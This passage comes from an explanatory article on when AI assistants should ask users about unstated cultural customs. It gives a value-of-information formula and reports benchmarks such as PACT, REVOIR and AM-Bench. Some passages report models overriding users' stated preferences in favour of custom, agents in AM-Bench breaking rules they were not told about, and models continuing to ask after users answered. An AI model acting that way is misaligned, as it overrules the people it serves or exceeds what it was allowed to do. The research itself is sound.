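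But we would also expect a high rate from a good guess. A statistician who knew only someone's age, education and continent would do best by predicting answers close to the group's typical ones, and would score far above 50 percent. The result shows that a profile lacks the information that would set this person apart from their group, not that GPT-5.1 used the profile badly.

When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with simulated chats about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4 percent. However, its accuracy was 0.54 with the career chats and 0.57 with the investment chats, slightly below the 0.58 it reached with no information. Its answers had moved away from the group's average without getting closer to the person's own views. Chats about investments may reveal little about someone's views on religion or family.

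Stored notes can strengthen the pull. In a preliminary test, Zhong and colleagues added notes about values, drawn from the survey, to the profile as a kind of memory, and GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. The survey covers values rather than manners, but an assistant runs the same risk if it keeps a note such as "the user is Korean" and applies it to every later request.

### When a person would rather not follow the custom

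Sometimes a person knows the local custom and wants to do something else. *Whose Norms?*, published in June 2026, describes PACT, a test of such cases. In one, a guest at an Indian dinner prefers to start eating while the food is hot, although the custom is to wait for the host. The model has to choose between the custom and the preference. The researchers varied the countries, ages and genders of the two people to produce more than 300,000 combinations.

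Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini chose the preference over the custom in about a third of cases, and Mistral 7B did so in under 1 percent. Llama's choices also depended on the other person's wishes. In one set of situations, it chose the preference 35 percent of the time when only the guest wanted it and 75 percent when both people did. Mistral usually chose the custom even when both people wanted something else, so it would have given two friends who both wanted to eat hot food advice that suited neither.

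Llama's responses also varied by country. It set custom aside most readily in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least readily in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Custom may be more binding in some of these places, but the pattern could equally come from stereotypes in the training data. Either way, a Pakistani user who wants to skip a custom would get less support than an Australian one.

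The researchers also asked 200 people in five countries what they would do in 63 of these situations and what most people would consider appropriate. The table shows how often participants chose the personal preference over the custom.

| Participants' country | What they would do | What most people would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
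| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

Most people would follow the custom, so it is a reasonable starting point. But an assistant that always applied it would go against what people wanted in 23 to 42 percent of cases. In South Africa and the United States, participants followed custom more often than they thought others would expect, which suggests that some people keep a custom even when nobody would mind if they dropped it. Each country had about 40 participants, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

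Participants disagreed most in situations set in their own country. They often recognised the custom but were more willing to set it aside, perhaps because they knew when people make exceptions. For distant countries, they were more likely to say they would follow the stated custom. The models showed the opposite pattern and were strictest when both people came from the same country and more lenient toward foreigners. An assistant that did the same would be most insistent about a custom with the people who best know its exceptions.

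The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24. PACT's two options leave out compromises, such as asking the host whether it is all right to start. GPT-4o also invented the preferences. The exact rates would probably differ with real requests, but a model seems unlikely to learn from someone's nationality alone whether they wanted to wait for the host.

### Whose convention governs

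PACT takes the custom from the recipient's country, where the scene is also set. In real requests, the customs of the user, the recipient and the place can all differ, so an assistant may read a clue correctly but follow the wrong set of customs. The table shows which convention applies in several examples.

| Request | Convention that governs | Useful clue | Misleading clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi wedding invitation | What the user calls this uncle | An earlier message from the user to him | The user's name |
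| Email to a supervisor in Japan | The supervisor's department | Emails from colleagues to the same supervisor | The user's nationality |
| Reply to a taxi driver in Iran | The place, whose customs the driver shares | The passenger's location | The language the passenger types in |
| Oven temperature | The scale on the oven | The country where the oven is | The country where the cook grew up |
| Health advice | The user's own customs | What the user has said about their habits | What people from that culture usually do |

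For the wedding invitation, the user and the uncle normally share the relevant custom because they are family. If the guest is a fiancé's uncle, the fiancé's family decides what to call him. Where the wedding is held may affect what guests wear, but not the word for a father's elder brother.

For the Japanese email, the recipient's convention matters most because the supervisor will judge the message by it. National custom is useful only as evidence of the department's habits. If the same supervisor moved to an office in Texas where everyone uses first names, an English email with a surname and job title might seem stiff, and a Japanese name alone would be a poor reason to write formally.

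The taxi passenger should follow the custom of the place and insist on paying. Their own background affects only the explanation, since someone who grew up with taarof already knows the custom. If an Iranian driver offered a free ride in Los Angeles, it would be less clear whether the driver meant it or was following Persian custom. Offering again to pay would be polite in either case.

Even when the recipient's convention determines how a message comes across, the user decides whether to follow it. A Korean woman who has stopped calling her husband's younger brother *doryeonnim* may know what his parents expect. If the assistant restored the word because it is correct Korean, it would overrule her choice. Likewise, an employee may want to sound respectful to a Japanese supervisor without accepting blame for a colleague's mistake.

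### Clues that justify skipping a question

The best clue is an example of the same two people following the custom. If the user has pasted an earlier message in which they call the uncle *tau*, the assistant can use that word without guessing the user's background. A statement of the missing fact, such as "he's my dad's older brother", is nearly as good if the assistant can work out the right word from it.

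An example of someone else's usage can mislead, because the right word for an uncle can depend on who is speaking. Suppose the user's cousin, a native speaker, calls an uncle they share *chacha*. The cousin's father is the eldest of three brothers, the uncle is the middle one and the user's father is the youngest. The cousin is right to say *chacha*, but the user should say *tau*, so an assistant that copied the cousin's word would get it wrong.

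An assistant can skip a question about a custom when the clues concern the person or place whose convention applies, strongly favour one background, and point to a custom that varies little among people who share that background. For example, if a user mentions a purchase from Fnac and gives a French phone number, the assistant can assume Celsius for an oven temperature, because the oven is probably in France and French ovens use Celsius. But the assistant can't infer from the same clues whether the user calls their boss *tu* or *vous*, because that can differ even between neighbouring offices.

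A single name, food or hobby rarely meets these conditions. The assistant can use it to choose between harmless options, such as which of two recipes to mention first. When the choice matters, it should check whether the answer would change for the next most likely background. If a user named Jun asks for an oven temperature, the assistant would use Celsius whether it assumed Japan or China, but its advice on how much cash to give at a wedding might differ between the two, and Jun may live in neither country.

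## When a question is worth its cost

If the clues don't settle which custom applies, the assistant can ask the user or go with its best guess. Comparing the two takes five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the assistant's best guess is right.
- *d* is the chance that the user notices a wrong guess.
- *k* is the cost of correcting a wrong guess that the user notices.
- *L* is the harm from a wrong guess that the user doesn't notice.
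- *c* is the cost of the question, including the time the user spends reading and answering it.

The value of a right result counts as 1, so if *k* is 0.2, a correction takes away a fifth of the right message's value to the user.

Suppose for now that the user's answer always tells the assistant which convention to follow. Asking is then worth 1 − *c*, the value of a right result minus the cost of the question.

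A guess can turn out in three ways. It is right with probability *p*, and the user gets the full value of 1. It is wrong and the user notices with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, which leaves 1 − *k* after the correction. It is wrong and goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), in which case the user has no right result and suffers the harm, for a value of −*L*. On average, guessing is worth

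$$p+(1-p)\big[d(1-k)-(1-d)L\big].$$

Asking is better when 1 − *c* is larger than this. Rearranging gives

$$c<(1-p)\big[dk+(1-d)(1+L)\big].$$

The square brackets contain the average loss from a wrong guess. The loss is *k* if the user notices the mistake and 1 + *L* if not. Multiplying the average by the chance of being wrong gives the highest cost at which a question is still worth asking.

### The wedding invitation in numbers

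Suppose, for illustration, that *chacha* is the assistant's best guess at the word for the user's uncle, with a 40 percent chance of being right (*p* = 0.4). The burden of correcting the word equals a fifth of the invitation's value (*k* = 0.2), and sending the wrong word does as much harm as sending the right one does good (*L* = 1).

A user who reads Hindi would probably notice a mistake, so let *d* be 0.9. The limit is 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.228. The assistant should ask only if the question costs less than about 23 percent of the value of the invitation. "What do you call him?" probably costs less than that, but a list of five questions might not.

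If *d* is 0.1 for a user who doesn't read Hindi, the limit rises to 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.092, so asking is better than guessing at almost any realistic level of inconvenience.

The limit exceeds the invitation's value of 1 because guessing is now worse than writing nothing, with an average value of −0.092. If a question cost more than 1, the assistant would do best to write nothing.

The assistant may also be able to write an invitation without any word for "uncle". If that version were worth 0.8, asking would be better only if it cost less than 0.2, whether or not the user reads Hindi. The formula compares asking only with guessing, so the assistant should first check whether a safe wording exists.

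The next table shows how the limit changes with the assistant's confidence and the user's ability to notice a mistake, while *k* and *L* stay the same.

| Chance that the guess is right | User notices 90% of mistakes | User notices 50% | User notices 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.228 | 0.660 | 1.092 |
| 80% | 0.076 | 0.220 | 0.364 |
| 95% | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.091 |

A question is worth more when the assistant is 80 percent sure and the user can't read Hindi (0.364) than when it is 40 percent sure and the user can (0.228). The assistant would have to be about 87 percent sure with the user who can't read Hindi before the two questions were worth the same. An assistant that considers only its own confidence would ignore whether the user can read Hindi, and would ask too little when only the recipient can recognise the error.

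### Messages already sent and bookings already made

So far the invitation has been a draft in a chat window, but an assistant with access to the user's messages might send it without showing the user first. A user who reads Hindi would still notice the wrong word, though perhaps only after the uncle had read it, and correcting it would take a second message and an apology. If that raises *k* from 0.2 to 1, the limit rises from 0.228 to 0.66, even though the assistant is just as sure of the word as before.

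The same effect occurs with bookings. Suppose a user writes "book the train for 03/04", which means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. From the clues, the assistant is 90 percent sure the user means April, and turning up on the wrong day would do three times as much harm as the right ticket would do good (*L* = 3).

If the ticket is cheap to change and the confirmation spells out the month, *k* might be 0.1 and *d* 0.9. The limit is then 0.049, and the assistant should probably book without asking. If the ticket is non-refundable and the confirmation repeats "03/04", *k* might be 1 and *d* 0.2, which raises the limit to 0.34, about seven times as high. Spelling out the month in the confirmation helps because it raises *d* with almost no effort from the user.

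### Thresholds for acting and asking

Decision theorists call the expected improvement from learning something before acting the value of information. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, gave the idea a standard form. The right-hand side of the formula above is the value of information for a question whose answer would remove all uncertainty. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) recounts that Rao and Daumé used this quantity in 2018 to rank clarifying questions, and that several groups have since applied it to language models.

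*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early application to software assistants. The program, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Suppose, for illustration, that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if not, and that doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants one and 1 if not. Asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants one and 0.7 if not, less than 1 in both cases because it interrupts the user. If the probability that the user wants an appointment is *q*, the expected value is *q* for opening the calendar, 1 − *q* for doing nothing, and 0.7 + 0.1*q* for asking. Doing nothing is best when *q* is below about 27 percent, asking is best from there to about 78 percent,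 and opening the calendar is best above that.

These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. On a large screen the calendar is less of a nuisance, so the threshold is lower. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds. When it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing an hour. An assistant can similarly leave out a kinship term it isn't sure of.

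A confidence threshold that suits one task may be wrong for another. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value of Information* with a guessing game in which a language model earned 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. Each question carried the same penalty in both versions. A model that used the value of information to decide whether to ask another question kept questioning patients for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it, because a wrong diagnosis lost more points than a wrong animal guess.

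Dong and colleagues also varied the penalty, in points, for asking a question. When the penalty was 0.01, the best of the simpler methods for Gemini 2.5 Flash was to ask until the model was 90 percent confident. At 0.10 the best confidence threshold was 50 percent, and at 0.20 it was best not to ask at all. The value-of-information method needed no such tuning and beat the best simpler method at the three lowest penalties, scoring 5.01 to 3.65 at 0.05, for example. It scored lower at the two highest penalties, 1.38 to 2.28 and −0.96 to 0. The negative score means that the model lost more points by asking questions than it gained from the answers, so it must have overestimated what it would learn.

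People seem to weigh uncertainty and stakes in a roughly similar way. In the first of two experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan et al., 2026), 125 participants chose how a bartender should respond to a customer who asks what drinks there are. When the bartender didn't know what kind of drink the customer wanted, participants tended to choose a clarifying question if the menu was long and a full list of the drinks if it was short.

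In the second experiment, 120 participants rated how likely they would be to ask a question, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when the instruction was unclear, but only 4 or 5 points more likely when a mistake would be serious. Tsvilodub and colleagues had expected uncertainty to matter most when mistakes were serious, but its effect was nearly the same for trivial and serious mistakes. Participants were responding to imagined scenes, and people might be more careful in real ones.

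### Answers that would not change the message

Many systems choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured as entropy. Information gain is a poor guide to which question to ask, because an answer can greatly reduce the assistant's uncertainty without changing what it does.

Suppose a user wants an invitation for an uncle who is equally likely to be the mother's brother or the father's sister's husband. Asking which he is would provide one bit of information in any language. If the invitation is in Hindi, the assistant needs the answer to choose between *mama* and *phupha*. In Tamil, both men can be called *mama*, so the assistant would write the same message either way, and even a short question would waste time.

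*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive can help the assistant choose, but asking which airline the user prefers can't, even though the answer may reveal a good deal about the user.

Information gain also doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. For example, an assistant might be helping a cook follow a recipe that leaves two conventions unstated. The recipe's "cup" is equally likely to be the American one or the slightly larger metric one, so asking about it would gain a full bit, but the difference hardly affects the dish. The assistant thinks the oven temperature is in Celsius, but there is a 5 percent chance that it is in Fahrenheit. Asking about that would gain only 0.29 bits. If using the wrong cup causes a loss of 0.02 and using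 the wrong temperature scale causes a loss of 2, the question about the cup is worth 0.01 and the one about the oven is worth 0.1.

*CLAIM* (2026) avoids part of the problem. Its method has several models answer the user's request, groups answers with the same meaning and picks the question whose answer would most reduce disagreement between the groups. In the Tamil case every model would presumably write *mama*, so there would be no disagreement to reduce. But the method would still prefer the question about the cup, because it doesn't account for the consequences.

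A question's value also depends on whether the model uses the answer well. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate that value by experiment. Starting from the same point in a conversation, they have a model ask a particular question and continue several times, let it continue several more times without requiring the question, and compare the results. They use these comparisons to train both the model and a smaller component that picks questions, and they repeat the comparisons because a question's value changes as the model improves.

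In tests with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this training beat every other method on average in all ten settings. A simpler value-of-information rule without the training raised the score on a travel-planning task from 27 to 49 percent but lowered it on another task from 49 to 39 percent, so even a sound rule can evidently lower scores when a weak model supplies the estimates.

### How REVOIR decides

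In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present REVOIR, the most detailed system of this kind for language models. It works through prompts alone, without extra training.

A conversation can be modeled as an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The user and the assistant work toward the same goal, but at first only the user knows what it is. This gives the assistant a reason to ask questions, since it can't do well without learning what the user wants. In the conversational version, the score is the value of the final result minus the burden of reading questions, writing answers and dealing with wrong actions. Only the user's preferences determine the score, so an uncle's hurt feelings count only as far as the user cares about them.

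For the wedding invitation, REVOIR would work like this:

1. It lists possible intents, such as an invitation for a father's younger brother or for a mother's brother. It scores how well each one fits the conversation and turns the scores into probabilities.
2. It drafts an invitation and scores the draft against every intent on the list. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
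3. It drafts several questions. For each question and each intent, it simulates the user's reply, revises the probabilities, writes a new invitation and scores that. The average score, minus the cost of reading the question and answering it, is the value of asking.
4. If the user will be able to correct a draft, it also simulates the correction and adds the value of a second attempt to the value of acting.
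5. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting. After the user replies, it starts again.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it may miss a pair of questions that help only when the user answers both. For example, the reply "he's my dad's brother" is of little use until the user adds whether he is older or younger than their dad.

### REVOIR's results

The first test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. Another language model played the user, who had one version in mind. In one condition the assistant's answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Correctness runs from 0 to 1, and a model that had the right answer and only rephrased it scored 0.619.

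| Method | Questions (answer final) | Correctness | Questions and corrections (user can correct) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR with information gain as its aim | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |

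REVOIR's answers were no better than the ordinary agent's, but it needed about half as many exchanges with the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, its answers were better. The two methods that aim to reduce uncertainty were nearly as correct as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR asked roughly one question per conversation, instead of two, when the user could correct an answer. That fits the rule, since a question is worth less when mistakes are easy to notice and fix. But REVOIR sets the chance of a correction equal to the chance that its preferred intent is wrong, which assumes that the user catches every mistake (*d* = 1). This was reasonable in the test, where the simulated user knew which film they meant. A user who can't read Hindi would not make the corrections REVOIR relies on, so it would ask too few questions.

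The test also left out two of the downsides in the rule. A wrong answer could score zero but never less, so the scoring didn't capture harm such as offending an uncle. Questions of up to 100 words and replies of up to 50 carried no penalty, so the results don't show how well REVOIR handles the burden of a brief interruption.

The second test, ADAPT, is more like dealing with customs that a user hasn't mentioned. An assistant in a simulated home prepares a meal for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of those preferences that the meal satisfies. Some of the simulated people had appeared in the training data or examples, and others were new.

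| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
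| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, while the fine-tuned model satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did slightly better than a model that asked 22 questions. It stopped after two questions because it predicted no further improvement, not because of the penalty for asking, which was almost zero in this test.

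The decision rule accounts for only part of the gain. The figures in the table come from a version that kept a separate probability for each preference. A version that used the same rule but kept probabilities for whole sets of preferences satisfied only 33 to 36 percent without examples, about the same as the ordinary agent. Most of the gain without examples therefore came from a better record of what the assistant did and didn't know. For customs, this suggests tracking the side of the family, the uncle's age and the tone of the message separately.

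Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether ordinary agents would ask better questions if they reasoned longer. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort on the factual questions. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models spend the extra effort composing a better answer instead of considering whether they need more information. Letting an assistant think longer may therefore make it more likely to write *chacha* without asking.

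When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered at once with some reasoning, it often listed several versions of the film with the actor in each, and it scored higher than any method that asked questions. The scoring favoured long lists because it didn't penalise length. Still, two or three labelled options can sometimes serve a user better than a question or a guess.

### When the model does not know that customs vary

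An assistant has to estimate *p*, *d*, *k* and *L* itself, and its estimate of *p* is especially doubtful for customs. A model that fails to detect that a convention varies will rate its guess as almost certainly right.

Suppose *chacha* has a 40 percent chance of being right, but the model estimates 95 percent. For a user who can't read Hindi, the model would calculate that a question is worth at most 0.091, when the true figure is 1.092. It would then not ask a question that costs 0.2, and the user would lose more than five times that much on average.

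Recent models underestimate how much customs vary. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared average survey ratings in 90 societies with predictions from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the survey, more than 25,000 people rated 150 everyday situations, each combining a behaviour, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, with a setting.

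The models predicted differences between societies less than half as large as those in the survey. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For the average situation, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, perhaps because people write more about the former. Prompts in the local language helped only modestly.

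Eriksson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned more than these numbers show, since a model can be bad at turning what it has learned into a rating. That would help little here, because the decision rule also needs the model to express what it has learned as numbers.

Models differ in how often they decline to commit to an answer. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture in eleven languages or language groups. GPT-5.5 answered wrongly 43 percent of the time and declined to commit less than 2 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 answered wrongly 22 percent of the time and declined 39 percent of the time, but it gave fewer right answers (40 percent against 55). These were factual questions with one correct answer, so they don't show how either model would handle a request that doesn't specify which kind of uncle is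 meant. But the same rule for when to ask would probably produce many more clarifying questions from one model than from the other.

A possibility missing from the model's list is an even bigger problem than a wrong probability. If REVOIR listed only the father's elder and younger brothers, every simulated user would have one of those uncles in mind. Asking which side of the family the uncle is on would seem pointless, because all the simulated users would give the same answer. Running more simulations would only reinforce that result.

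### When the user's answer does not settle the matter

The rule so far assumes that the user answers and that the answer leads to the right message. Simulated users make this look easier than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information early and rarely sounded unsure, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. Even the human participants had written instructions telling them what they wanted, which someone writing to a fiancé's uncle does not have.

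Some simulated users are less helpful. M R and colleagues instructed theirs to deflect open-ended questions and to say so when they had no preference. Depending on the assistant, the simulated user deflected 5 or 15 percent of questions and had no preference on another 15 or 17 percent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated a user who brushed off a fifth of REVOIR's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." With two Llama models, REVOIR still gave the best answers when the answer was final.

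Nine people also checked a sample of the conversations. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it had rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulation suggests, sometimes because they don't notice that the answer is wrong. REVOIR has not yet been tested with real users in live conversations.

The rule can allow for answers that don't settle the matter. Let *r* be the chance that the message is right after the assistant has asked, including the times when the user doesn't know or the model uses the answer badly. Asking is then better when

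$$c<(r-p)\big[dk+(1-d)(1+L)\big].$$

In Pardasani and Singh's test, the best model wrote an accepted kinship term about 72 percent of the time when the prompt stated the relationship. With *r* = 0.72, the limit for a user who can't read Hindi falls from 1.092 to 0.58. For a user who can read it, the limit falls from 0.228 to 0.12, which even a short question might exceed.

This version assumes that users check the message equally carefully whether or not the assistant asks a question. They may check less carefully after answering one, since participants who did so in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues reported less need to double-check the result. Suppose the user who reads Hindi notices 90 percent of mistakes after a silent guess but only 50 percent after answering a question. The average loss from mistakes is 0.228 if the assistant guesses and 0.28 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.308 if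 it asks. The 50 percent figure is invented, but if the drop were that large, even a question that took no time or effort to answer would leave the user worse off.

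## How often models ask, and why they usually answer instead

Language models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when someone asks them whether it is, but they rarely ask the user what they meant.

Most measurements of how often models ask come from factual questions, office tasks and programming, and they usually count each reply as either a question or an answer. An assistant that wrote the wedding invitation with *chacha* and explained its choice would count as having answered, so a low rate of questions doesn't show how often models make assumptions without stating them.

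### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models from 2025 or earlier on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that annotators labeled ambiguous or clear. "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" is ambiguous because the American and British broadcasts began on different dates. The models responded to every question, and another model checked whether each reply included a question for the user. In a separate test, the same ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table gives the results for six of the ten models.

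| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

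Eight of the ten models recognised between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous questions, yet none asked about more than 5 percent of them. The models had instructions to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions.

Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they recognize ambiguity less well than it first appears. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its judgments were hardly better than guesses. GPT-4.1 was among the best at distinguishing the two, but if it had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked unnecessarily about half of the clear questions. Models would need to judge ambiguity more accurately as well as act on their judgments.

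Su and Cardie then gave the models Wikipedia passages relevant to each question. Answers became more accurate, but no model asked for clarification on ambiguous questions more often, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9 to 2.4 percent. The researchers suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that they can answer. Similarly, an assistant that looks up Japanese email etiquette might find enough to answer and never ask how this department addresses its supervisors.

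### Newer models

More recent models also rarely ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) removed information from 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article." GPT-5.4 responded with a question to 10.8 percent of the shortened requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6 percent. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 asked 5.1 percent of the time, about the same as the highest rate among the older models Su and Cardie tested.

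When the researchers removed only the goal and kept the details, the three models asked between 1.6 and 8.8 percent of the time. Those figures are less worrying, because a request for five bullet points on an article's economic implications still sounds like a request for a summary, while "Help me work on this article" gives the assistant much less information.

Instructions can make a model ask more often, but not necessarily at the right times. A prompt that encouraged questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of asking from 2 to 47 percent on the vaguest requests, but also from under 2 to 43 percent on complete ones.

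Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help either. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested asked fewer questions than ambiguous programming tasks required, and that reasoning did not make them ask more. This fits the REVOIR researchers' finding that extra reasoning effort mostly goes into the answer.

When models do ask, their questions can be specific. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which a person tells a model which piece to place, sometimes ambiguously. In nearly all their questions, the models named the piece they might confuse with another. But GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that the researchers couldn't tell whether its questions came at the right moments.

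### Missing goals and missing rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an unstated custom. It tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, on 48 tasks, including setting access permissions for a directory and transcribing audio. The researchers withheld the goal, some necessary background or a rule about what the agent was allowed to do. They ran five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the model's input.

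| What the instructions left out | Runs in which the agent asked | Tasks finished | Runs that kept the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not reported | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Necessary background | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| A rule | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal soon gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but it can keep working without knowing a rule. When the agents weren't told the rule, they finished just as many tasks but nearly always broke it. Similarly, an assistant can write the whole wedding invitation without knowing which uncle will read it.

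The comparison is limited. Many of the rules concerned private data, and agents were scored on restrictions nobody had told them about, whereas an assistant may already know from its training that Japanese offices have rules about forms of address. The agents' questions also received no reply, which partly explains why they finished so few tasks when the goal was missing.

How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the five models and all the kinds of incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. A developer can evidently change how often an assistant asks without retraining the model.

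### Conversations with several turns

A user's reply to a clarifying question may not resolve it. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 simulated conversations in which some users gave vague, contradictory or irrelevant replies. For instance, one user, asked for the destination and dates of a trip, says "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." Because the instructions told the model to choose between answering and asking at every turn, the test measures how well models choose when they know they can ask, not how often they ask by default.

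All ten models chose less accurately on the third turn than on the first. GPT-4.1 fell from 77.7 to 55.9 percent and Qwen2.5-7B from 87.4 to 20.9 percent. The usual mistake was to answer too early. In the wedding example, a model might be told "he's my dad's brother" and write *chacha* without asking whether he is the elder or the younger.

Many models also made the mistake of asking questions when users didn't want to answer. When a user said "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine," the right choice was to go ahead. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 14.5 percent of such cases and GPT-4.1 in 40.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often kept asking even after users had given precise answers.

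Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. They mark a vague reply as a reason to ask again, but a real user who says "early spring" may have no exact dates in mind.

Luo and colleagues got better results without retraining the model by splitting the decision into steps. Before each reply, the model listed what information was still missing and predicted whether the user was likely to cooperate. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 71.2 to 88.4 percent. With users who declined to say more, accuracy rose from 44.4 to 81.7 percent.

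### Timing in long tasks

When an agent asks matters more if it works for a long time before showing its result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before discovering that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Whether "Q1" means the fiscal or the calendar quarter is a workplace convention that colleagues rarely spell out.

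In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, three models each worked through 100 sessions of simulated office tasks with incomplete instructions and could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through, and Claude's came 50 percent of the way through.

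To measure the effect of such delays, the researchers ran other sessions in which the models couldn't ask and a message supplied the missing information at a fixed point. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the goal was the missing information.

| Tasks | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
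| Short tasks with software tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Repairing code | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Office work | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 20% |

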